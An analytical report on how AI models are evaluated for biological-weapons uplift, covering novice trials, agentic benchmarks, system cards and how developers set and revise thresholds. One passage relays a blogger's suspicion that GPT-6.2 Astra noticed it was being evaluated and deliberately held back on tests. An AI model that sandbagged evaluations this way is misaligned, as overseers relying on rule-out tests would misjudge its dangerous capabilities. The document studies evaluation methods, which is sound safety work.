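Novices with a model usually do worse than the model's test scores suggest. In February 2026, two groups outside the model developers published trials of novices using mid-2025 models, the generation that included o3. On written biology questions, novices with models scored far above novices with only the internet, but usually below the models alone. In a physical laboratory, 5.2% of novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. A reanalysis in November found that many of the novices with models had made mistakes in planning one of the tasks, before manual skill could affect the result.

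### Written questions, with and without a model

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as film, English and psychology, answered the written questions, alternating between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 had technical training and some programming experience, and typically did one long task under one of these conditions. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

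On VCT, the novices averaged 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. On HPCT, their average rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The largest gain was on a coding task, from 16.7% to 77.8%.

Novices got about 55% of VCT statements right without a model and about 77% with one, according to the same rough conversion that gave 74% for the virologists. Guessing would get about 50% right, so the fivefold rise in the novices' VCT score started from close to chance.

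Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio, which divides each group's chance of success by its chance of failure and compares the results. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about the study, objects that the multiplier sounds impressive only until one sees that people with models still got most answers wrong. This is a fair warning about the headline figure, but a low score on these tests does not necessarily mean low competence, since virologists also got most VCT questions wrong.

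| Test | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, in SecureBio's run) |
| HPCT | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| MBCT | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | | 21.1% (best model) |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, all except MBCT. The novices had an advantage, because they had at least three times as long per question. The result shows that people no longer need specialist training to get a specialist's score, but it doesn't show that a novice with a model is a better virologist than an expert.

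### Why users scored below their own models

A novice who copied o3's answers on VCT would have scored about 44%, roughly 39 points higher than novices with only the internet. The novices with models scored about 23 points higher. The comparison is approximate because the novices answered only 60 of the 322 questions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro more than any other model.

The novices who scored 28% did not have the latest models, which score 55% to 61%. Hindustan Times compares the novices' score with those models' scores, which makes the gap look about twice as large. Nobody has published VCT scores for novices using a model that scores 61% on its own.

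The novices' habits explain some of the shortfall. About 83% of those with models tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers. Checking is usually sensible, but someone who knows no virology may reject a correct answer because a web page seems to contradict it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

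If so, users could close much of the gap just by trusting the models more, even if the models didn't improve. A developer would be unwise to count on people continuing to use its model badly. But deferring to the model would help only so much, because o3 got more than half of VCT's questions wrong. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, so they couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones.

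On two of the tests, people with models did at least as well as models alone, but these results are weak evidence that a person adds something to a model. On HPCT, the scores were practically tied. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, the novices scored 27.8%, which is what five right answers out of 18 would give. Some participants had also found questions from the exam posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for it early.

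On a long virology design task, novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that they removed most of the models' advantage by giving everyone the published paper the task was based on. If they are right, much of a model's help on such tasks comes from finding the right source. The evidence is weak, however, because the instructions for human participants accidentally omitted part of the task.

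The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" misuse, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Language models coded the participants' comments, and flagged refusals by a model even for 22% of participants who were working without one. Few people used Claude Opus 4, which had ASL-3 safeguards, so the finding provides little evidence about those safeguards. The questions also came from tests, and a filter that allows a question about a failed experiment might still block a request for help with a weapon.

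### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these tests involved hands-on laboratory work. A co-author of the second trial wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that nobody knew whether a novice could use a model with o3's test scores to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested this in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site ran it near Boston with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

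The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and ran without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning their group.

Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol and no training on the equipment. They had to pick their materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The researchers used a virus that does not cause disease, and no task depended on the output of the one before it.

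The trial is better designed than most uplift trials, including those run by developers. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, was one of three funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

| | With models | Internet only |
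| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people without them would complete the core sequence. Both groups did far worse, and the expected advantage from using a model did not appear.

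Growing cells was the exception. People with models succeeded about six days sooner, and among participants who attended regularly, their higher success rate was statistically significant. That significance deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about 19% of the time. But the success rate among all participants was also higher with models, and the difference only narrowly missed significance, so a real benefit on this task is more likely than not.

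Models also seemed to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in the cloning task, the share of people who reached it was larger in the group with models.

### What the 1.4× estimate means

So few people finished that each task alone gave little information about the size of any effect. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with a loose assumption about the effect and updates it with the data. The model treats the tasks as related but not identical, so the estimate for each task draws on data from the others. It also accounts for differences in skill among participants.

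The statistical model also predicted the effect of AI models on a new task of the same general kind. It estimated that people with AI models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed as people with the internet alone, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 30 out of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 43 would succeed with AI models, with an interval from 22 to 79. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

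The same Bayesian model gave an estimate of 1.32 for the effect on the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is well below the 2.9 or so (1.42³) that comes from multiplying the per-task estimate across the three core tasks. One reason may be that the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, so gains on separate tasks overlap. Another may be that AI models did not help people finish the cloning task.

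The conventional analysis of the core sequence gave a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval for a typical task has the same upper limit, apparently by coincidence. Both intervals are consistent with models making novices somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful.

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people with models had finished, their rate would have been 7.8%, and the result would have been a small advantage for models instead of a small disadvantage. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. Because the actual rate was about a third of that, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect.

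| Core success with models, if 6.6% succeed without | Chance that the trial would detect the difference |
| --- | --- |
| About 12% (odds doubled) | 36% |
| About 17% (odds tripled) | 73% |

By the standard sample-size formula, a study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than three times as many as took part.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the main result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect". This seems right for an effect as large as the one in the written tests, where accuracy more than tripled. The trial is much weaker evidence against a doubling, which would matter a great deal if the task were dangerous.

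### Was it the hands or the advice?

When the trial came out, many readers took it as evidence that laboratory skill was the barrier. Some of the participants' reports support this view. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells or careful technique look like. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

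People also varied widely in how much they used the models. Some barely used them, and 40% apparently never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Heavier users did no better at growing cells, and neither did people who uploaded more images, so more use of the same models would probably not have changed the result much.

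The other possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues noted that the models frequently produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the cloning task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to see how often this mattered. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the part of the cloning task in which participants choose which pieces of DNA to combine, which is done on a computer and needs no manual skill.

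The original coding counted 56 of the 77 people with models as having requested the right materials, though many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and then used a wrong combination. Twelve of the 56 (21%) completed the task, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted using what each person's notebook recorded for the last attempt.

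| Stage, among people with models | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used a correct combination | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. By this count, the other 31 had plans that would have failed however well they carried them out.

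The 41% is probably too high as an estimate of how well novices in general manage the manual step. The 29 were not a random sample of the group, since someone careful enough to find the right combination may also be more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway. Counting only the last attempt adds another bias, because a person who had the right plan, spoiled it by hand and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure, while everyone who succeeded necessarily had a workable plan.

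How much good advice would have helped depends on how the other 31 would have done with a workable plan. Nobody knows this, but a few assumptions show the range:

| Success rate of the 31 with a workable plan | Total who complete the task | Share of all 77 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 12 | 16% |
| 21%, half the rate of the 29 | 18 | 24% |
| 41%, the same rate as the 29 | 25 | 32% |

Better advice could have doubled the number of successes, or made no difference. Even in the best case, most of the group would have failed this one task. The counts also leave out the internet group, so they can't show how it compared with the people who had models.

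The bad advice came even though the best models had already matched human experts on CloningScenarios, which tests this kind of work. Hong and colleagues had used scores on that test when they selected the models. A model with an expert's score can still advise novices badly, because a test question supplies all the relevant information in an expert's words, while a novice may leave out something essential without knowing that it matters. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse than 2026 models on low-quality prompts.

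They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is plausible for planning, but the inference also has a selection problem. They chose the DNA step partly because they expected models to solve it, and because its outcome was easy to check, so progress there is weak evidence of progress on steps that depend on touch or on judging a sample by eye. A participant with a newer model would also have had a different conversation from the start, which could have gone better or worse than the model's answers to old prompts suggest.

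### What each design can show about a high score

The two trials used models of the same generation, so a difference in models can't explain why written scores rose so much and laboratory success did not. But novices without models started from different levels. On VCT they scored close to chance, which left a lot of room for improvement. In the laboratory, more than half of the internet group grew cells, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the improvement would have been only 1.8-fold.

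The time available may matter too. A model that finds the relevant facts at once helps a lot when someone has 90 minutes to answer a question, but they may need it less if they have eight weeks to watch videos, fail and try again. The earlier successes at growing cells fit this explanation. But in the written trial, novices without models hardly improved over time, so extra time does not always make up for the lack of a model.

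| Design | What it can show about a high score | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question test such as VCT | The model can answer well-posed questions | Whether a novice can ask for the answer, recognise it and use it |
| Written trial (Zhang and colleagues) | Novices can turn much of the model's ability into better answers | Whether they could carry out the work |
| Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) | How much difference the model makes to physical results | Small or moderate effects, and why people failed |
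| Reanalysis (Rodriguez and colleagues) | At which step people with models failed | What they would have done with better advice |

The laboratory trial comes closest to the danger that developers worry about, but its participants had some advantages over a real attacker and some disadvantages. They had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, as a real attacker would. But they could work only during the sessions, whereas an attacker might be more motivated, practise for longer and become much better at using models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

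The result is also becoming outdated quickly. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues still refer to such studies as future work. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. VCT scores have risen considerably since that summer, so the only large laboratory trial tested models well behind those available now.

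## Which harder tests took over from the question sets?

The newer biology tests give a model tasks instead of questions. The model runs as an agent, with a command line and scientific software, and must produce a finished product such as a DNA design or a working program. By 2026 leading agents were beating biologists at much of this work too. For several of the newest tests, nobody has settled what score should worry a developer.

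Harder question sets such as World-Class Biology and TroubleshootingBench are still written tests, so they still need experts who know the right answers. A test that asks for a finished product often needs no answer key, because a tester can run the program or compare the design with its specification, even if no expert could have produced it. This avoids the limit Donoughe described, at least for tasks where success is easy to define.

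Once developers treated their models as past the novice threshold, they also wanted to measure a different danger, which was how much faster or further a trained team could go with a model's help. An agent that does a week of a biologist's computing overnight helps her far more than the answer to a question she could have answered herself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, a demonstration of scientific use rather than a safety test, gives an idea of the level reached by November 2026. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, though specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates.

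### ABC-Bench and its experts

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three kinds of task that combine biology with programming. In the first, the agent designs pieces of DNA that will join into a given sequence. In the second, it writes the program for a laboratory robot that mixes and joins such pieces. The third tests how well DNA order screening holds up against an agent, and three of the eight models refused it outright.

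Each model tried each task ten times. For comparison, biologists with a PhD or similar experience, and at least two years of Python programming, spent 175 hours on the same tasks. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

| | DNA design | Robot program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused over half) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused over half) | 1.00 |
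| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Experts, average | 0.33 | 0.20 |

The scores exclude refused attempts, and a perfect score is 1.00. Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert on all three tasks, although a model that refused a whole task had no score to compare. On the robot task, six of the eight models did at least as well as the best of the nine experts.

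On DNA design, the twelve experts' scores appear to have been sharply split, with seven scoring nothing, four scoring about 0.75 and one getting full marks. This pattern fits the experts' average and its margin of error, as well as each model's rank among the experts, which Liu and colleagues also report. If it is right, the median expert scored zero, and a model could beat that expert by getting anything right. The five experts who succeeded would have averaged 0.80, close to the eight models' average of 0.84, so the models' advantage was mostly that they rarely failed completely.

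Some of those zeros may be poor evidence of the experts' skill in biology. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several submissions, and they note that a specialist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand instead of writing a program. The format therefore favored the models. The experts received $200 per task for reasonable effort, whatever they scored, so ABC-Bench doesn't show whether they would do better if their pay depended on the result. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have raised the scores, because some experts might have spent less time on research and more on checking their work.

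Unlike VCT, ABC-Bench gives partial credit, so a robot program can earn most of the marks and still produce nothing useful when someone runs it. A score of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean that the program works 73% of the time.

Liu and colleagues chose tasks that match steps on a path to a hazardous result, so that researchers might one day use a fuller set to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. If an agent succeeded at each step 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete three steps 73% of the time and ten steps 35% of the time. Partial-credit scores can't be used in that calculation, and the three tasks cover only part of the path.

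They did check one task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot, using photographs of the equipment and the instructions from a commercial DNA kit. A person set everything up and pasted any error messages back to the model until the program ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. That result would not be surprising even if the true success rate were about 40%, so the experiment shows that the method can work, but not how reliable it is.

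The model did better with the real robot than in simulation, probably because the person kept sending errors back to it until the program ran. In the simulated test, the model could have checked its own work but often didn't. This suggests that the simulated test's scores underestimate what a patient user could get from the model. The robot also does some of the handling that the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had to do themselves, although someone still has to own and load the robot.

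### A test that models had passed before its publication

Anthropic and OpenAI were using ABC-Bench tasks in 2025, a year before the paper appeared. By publication, three of the eight models had a perfect score on at least one task.

Scores on the DNA design task were close to the maximum even earlier. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, scored 0.96 without refusing any attempts. Opus 4 refused most attempts and scored lower on the rest. A developer who ranked the two models by this task would have given the stronger safeguards to Sonnet 4, whereas Anthropic gave them to Opus 4. On the robot task, Opus 4 scored higher, as expected, with 0.93 to Sonnet 4's 0.51.

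Models did best where the method is well documented, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the models were weaker at creative leaps. They say the test's main limitation is that an agent can do most of the work by writing code. Programming is one of the things language models do best, so success on this test may not carry over to other kinds of biological work.

Anthropic's own replacement tests did not last any longer. It had six computational biology tasks, each with a lower threshold, and a score below that threshold was reassuring. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the threshold on three tasks. Three months later, Opus 4.6 exceeded it on all six. Anthropic could no longer use the tasks to rule out that Opus 4.6 could help experts towards novel weapons, though it did not conclude that the model could.

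Experts also scored far below AI on the creative biology questions. Biology PhDs got 14%, close to SecureBio's early guess, while Opus 4.6 got 60.3%. The test had lacked a human baseline until then, but the model was already too far ahead for the baseline to help with a decision. As with VCT, the answer keys may partly explain the low human score.

Developers also write tests of this type to show that their models are useful. In Anthropic's BioMysteryBench, a model must solve a research puzzle using biological data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, with 100 tasks on reading raw results from routine experiments. OpenAI objected that earlier tests relied on images selected for scientific papers, while real laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. The skills overlap heavily with those in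 the safety tests, so a company that improves its model on BioBasicsBench should expect some of the gain to appear in its risk evaluations as well.

### Using and rebuilding biological AI tools

Specialised AI models can predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein, but running them and combining their results takes expertise. SecureBio built two tests around these tools. In ABLE, an agent uses biological AI tools to work through a protein design task with potential for misuse. In ReproBAIT, the agent gets the scientific papers that describe such a tool and must build a working version.

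A pre-release assessment in April 2026 included ABLE. The model had beaten all the human experts on the question sets. SecureBio called the model's results on ABLE and ABC-Bench strong but less conclusive, even though these harder tests are closer to real work.

SecureBio reported that a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% on ReproBAIT, depending on the task. Scores above 100% seem to mean that the agent's tool outperformed the published one. Unlike a question set, ReproBAIT has no fixed ceiling and lets testers measure performance without asking anyone's opinion. But the score only compares the agent's tool with existing software, so it doesn't show how long a skilled programmer would have needed or whether one could have done better. A model may also have seen the public papers or the original code during training.

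A stronger test of this kind could also become irrelevant if models no longer need specialised tools. In protein work that OpenAI published in November, general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and ordinary programming, without such tools. OpenAI says its latest models matched or beat specialised ones on most of the computer-based tasks it tried, although they were clearly weak at predicting a complete protein structure. If this holds up, an agent that struggles with biological AI tools might not need them, and a low score on ABLE would be less reassuring than it looks.

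### What OpenAI tried on GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides its biology tests into those for the High threshold, those for the Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments". In October, OpenAI had already used newer tests, including one on predicting how a protein functions, alongside the old question sets for GPT-Rosalind-6. Three of the GPT-6.2 tests were new to the blogger Turner, who quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

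Bio-Probe tests how well a model predicts the results of experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics who had done the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The actual results serve as the answer key, and the model can't have read them online. A scientist with a model that predicts well could skip experiments that are likely to fail, which is one form of the acceleration that developers worry about.

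The test's weakness is that it has only 21 results. If each result is a yes or no, and a model with no insight would be right half the time, a model would need 15 correct answers before luck became an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that well only about 4% of the time. A model that was right two-thirds of the time would be a real help to a laboratory, but it would usually score below 15. Guessing may also do better than half, because scientists tend to test ideas they expect to work, so a model could score well by answering "probably" every time. Each unpublished result also stops being useful once its owner publishes it.

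EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent a method for making predictions in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is or what an enzyme does. OpenAI measures the method's accuracy on results the model has not seen, and grades its novelty separately because an accurate method may be a copy of a known one. OpenAI reasons that creative research ability could lead to dangerous work that nobody has thought to test for. Accuracy is easy to measure, but grading novelty again depends on someone's judgment of how different a method is from all earlier ones.

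The third test comes from an outside group, Sequitur Research, and simulates laboratory work that would take several weeks. The agent had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms and then plan how to check the results. It designed the experiment, operated the simulated instruments, dealt with its own mistakes and interpreted the data without guidance after the start. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so the results apply more to a well-funded team than to a lone amateur.

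A simulation contains only the problems its makers thought to include. Unexplained cell deaths, which set real laboratories back by weeks, are hard to simulate. Such omissions can make a model look more capable than it is, but a simulation can also understate a model's ability. In ABC-Bench, o4-mini-high did better with the real robot than with the simulated one.

Test results for GPT-6.2 Astra don't agree. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical-level ones, while Sequitur found large improvements. SecureBio's results were mixed. The reason may be that Sequitur's test is long and needs little human help, and the new model improved mainly at sustained work. Shorter tests would then miss most of the change.

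Thezvi suspects instead that the model recognised it was being tested and held back. OpenAI did find that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than its predecessor. But this is a guess based on a pattern of scores, and an ordinary lack of progress would produce much the same pattern. If a model did hold back, the damage would be worst on a rule-out test, where a low score is taken as evidence that the model lacks a capability. Removing a model's refusals, as OpenAI did for some testers, would not necessarily prevent this, because the model could still give deliberately poor answers.

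### When scores can't decide, ask experts

When the scores are inconclusive, developers turn to expert red-teaming, in which specialists judge whether the model's help would matter. Such red-teaming weighed heavily in the 2025 decisions on Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Deep Think. By late 2026 developers were using it for the expert threshold, where scored tests were least useful.

OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to try to draw out sensitive, unpublished information about known and new threats. They concluded, in a passage Turner quotes, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It had trouble combining known ideas into anything new.

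An expert can notice things that no score captures, such as whether a plausible suggestion would fail for a reason only specialists know. But this verdict is the opinion of two people. The exercise also fits the Critical threshold imperfectly, because it imitated the early steps of someone without specialised knowledge, not an expert working on a novel threat. A specialist who already had part of an idea and pressed the model for days might get more out of it. The verdict is reassuring about the model as a source of ideas, but it is much weaker evidence about how much the model could help someone who already has one.

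Outsiders can check very little of this. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group because it thought publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. That concern is reasonable, but it means readers can't see which prompts the experts used, how they judged the answers, or whether two other experts would have agreed. A developer could address some of these doubts without releasing anything hazardous, for example by having a second pair of experts grade the same answers independently and publishing how often the pairs agreed. It could also mix in answers from an older model without telling the experts which was which.

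SecureBio's virologists do something similar in their manual assessments, which test both a model's knowledge and how readily it answers high-risk questions. SecureBio says that it took OpenAI's advice on how to get the model's best performance but kept control of its methods, and that its full report compares the assessment with a published standard for independent evaluators. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That schedule allows time to test a model's answers to an expert, but not to run anything like an eight-week laboratory trial.

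### Did anyone fix a threshold in advance?

Of the newer tests, Anthropic's six computational tasks have the clearest thresholds set in advance, and Opus 4.6 crossed the lower threshold on all six. ABC-Bench compares models with biologists and ReproBAIT compares them with published tools, but neither comparison measures how dangerous a model is. A model could program a robot better than most biologists and add little to the risk, or it could do worse than most of them and still supply the one skill a particular team lacks.

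For Sequitur's simulation, OpenAI says that it and its partner "do not yet have an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. It also calls Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench exploratory. Running a test once or twice to see how models behave is a sensible first step, because a company that has never run a test has little basis for choosing a threshold. A number chosen too early can turn out to be meaningless, like the fivefold uplift that no participant in Anthropic's planning trial could have reached.

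Setting a threshold for a new test can take longer than the test stays useful. Models went from crossing half the thresholds on Anthropic's computational tasks to crossing all of them in three months. If a company needs to test two or three generations of models before it feels able to set a threshold, the models may have passed any sensible threshold by then, and the company will be choosing the number after seeing the results.

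A company could instead use a threshold to decide when more testing is needed. It could commit beforehand to running an expensive test, such as a trial with participants, before release if a model reaches a certain score on a cheap one. An imperfect threshold would be good enough for that, since setting it too low would lead to an unnecessary trial. OpenAI has an opportunity to do this. In the passages thezvi quotes, the company says it has begun preparing for a model that crosses its Critical threshold in biology, and is developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat modelling and safeguards. If it used those scenarios to set threshold scores for Bio-Probe and the laboratory simulation before testing its next model, outsiders could at least confirm that the scores were set first.

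## Is it fair to call the question tests mere proxies for knowledge?

The phrase "mere proxies for knowledge" fits WMDP, whose questions resemble a science quiz, better than VCT, whose questions virologists wrote from their own laboratory work. A high score on either test doesn't show that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help. But a developer that stresses this only after its model has passed may be explaining away an unwelcome result. Anthropic has described the same tests in successive system cards, so readers can check when each qualification first appeared.

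### How Anthropic's account of VCT changed

| Model | Threshold for VCT | Result | Role in the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Consistent expert level in every sub-field | Above the human baseline | Outweighed by other evidence |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | The average virologist's 22.1% | Above | Little, because Anthropic considered the test saturated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 22.1% | 48.3% | Mostly a comparison with earlier models |
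| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 22.1%, as a sign of "notable" capability | 59% | One of three automated tests for a threshold Anthropic already treated as crossed |

In the earliest of these cards, from February 2025, Anthropic reported that both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the model before it had surpassed the human baseline on VCT. The cards therefore can't show how Anthropic would have described the test while its models were still failing it.

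Anthropic's description of what VCT tests hardly changed. In the first three cards, Anthropic wrote that VCT assesses "virology-specific knowledge". In a post about its red team's work, which also covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it described a test of common laboratory troubleshooting scenarios. The post describes SecureBio's test more accurately, and someone who read only the cards could mistake VCT for a test of facts. However, Anthropic was already using the word "knowledge" in February 2025, so it did not introduce the word later to play the test down.

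The threshold changed more. In February 2025 Anthropic wanted to see expert-level performance in every sub-field, because it had found that human experts did well only in their own. No individual virologist could have met that standard. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the human baseline, but not whether it had met the standard. Three months later, Anthropic set the threshold at the average score SecureBio had just published, which is much easier for a model to reach. A company trying to avoid a worrying result would have raised the threshold. But Anthropic declared the test saturated in the same passage, so the lower threshold made no difference to the verdict on Opus 4.

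The February 2025 card has the weakest reasoning. Anthropic kept the ordinary safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because some routes to a weapon require specialised skill or tacit knowledge that "standard biology benchmarks" don't cover. That is a good objection to LAB-Bench, but SecureBio had designed VCT to test some of this tacit knowledge. Anthropic also had evidence from a planning trial, in which two groups with the model averaged 50% and 57%, well below the 80% it had registered in advance as a sign of ASL-3 capability. One participant scored 91%, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic still warned that its next model might well need ASL-3 safeguards, so it did not treat the pass as meaningless.

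### Limits stated before a pass, and after

In its February 2025 card, Anthropic called written trials like the planning trial much weaker proxies for real attempts, before any model had reached the level it considered dangerous. The measured uplift was about 2.1×, below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable, so the caveat was not an excuse for a bad result.

Anthropic's uncertainty about tacit knowledge is equally old. In the same card, it wrote that the experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some suspected its role as a barrier was overstated. Anthropic repeated the passage almost unchanged in May 2025 and again in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 scored more than twice the virologists' average on VCT. The repetition shows that Anthropic didn't invent the caveat to excuse one model, but it also means that, a year later, the company was no closer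 to saying how much the barrier matters.

Anthropic said in February 2025 that LAB-Bench was saturated and no longer a valid rule-out test, although its model had not reached the threshold of human-level performance on all four parts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have fallen short, since the later Claude Sonnet 4 did better on three parts and was still only approaching the human scores. Yet Anthropic's May card included the test again, with the old threshold and no mention of the February decision. Someone who read only that card might be reassured that Opus 4 fell well short of humans at interpreting figures, even though Anthropic had already said the test couldn't provide that reassurance. LAB-Bench still had its own section in Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

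In the May 2025 card, Anthropic called SecureBio's creative biology questions "weak proxies", but it did not use the phrase for VCT. It said a score similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would be weakly reassuring. It also warned of a "frog-boiling effect" with the same questions, and the later scores show how this can happen.

| Model | Creative biology score | Change from the model above |
| --- | --- | --- |
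| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 45% | +4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | +3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.4% | +3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.3% | +7.9 |

No single change is larger than the ±8 points that Anthropic gave for Opus 4's score, so each model seems to score roughly the same as the one before. But the changes add up to 19 points, almost half of the original score. By February 2026, Anthropic no longer listed parity with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the threshold. It repeated its warning about frog-boiling and said, as before, that it did not rely on this test for a strong rule-out.

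The clearest case of a developer qualifying a test result after a model passed involves two long virology tasks. A score above 80% on these was supposed to be positive evidence of ASL-3 capability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on the version Anthropic ran in February 2025. Opus 4 passed 80% on one task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 passed it on both. In the February 2026 card, Anthropic added that such a result does not automatically mean a model has reached a capability threshold, because its chief executive and another senior officer decide that based on all the evidence. By July, when it released Opus 5, Anthropic described a score of 80% only as "notable".

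The new wording did not weaken any safeguards, though it looks like a downgrade. Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, and it treated Opus 5 as past the novice threshold. The wording also matches how it had handled Opus 4, when Anthropic concluded from a score of 83% only that it couldn't rule the danger out. The drawback is that outsiders can no longer name in advance an automated score that would settle the question.

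### The case for calling them proxies

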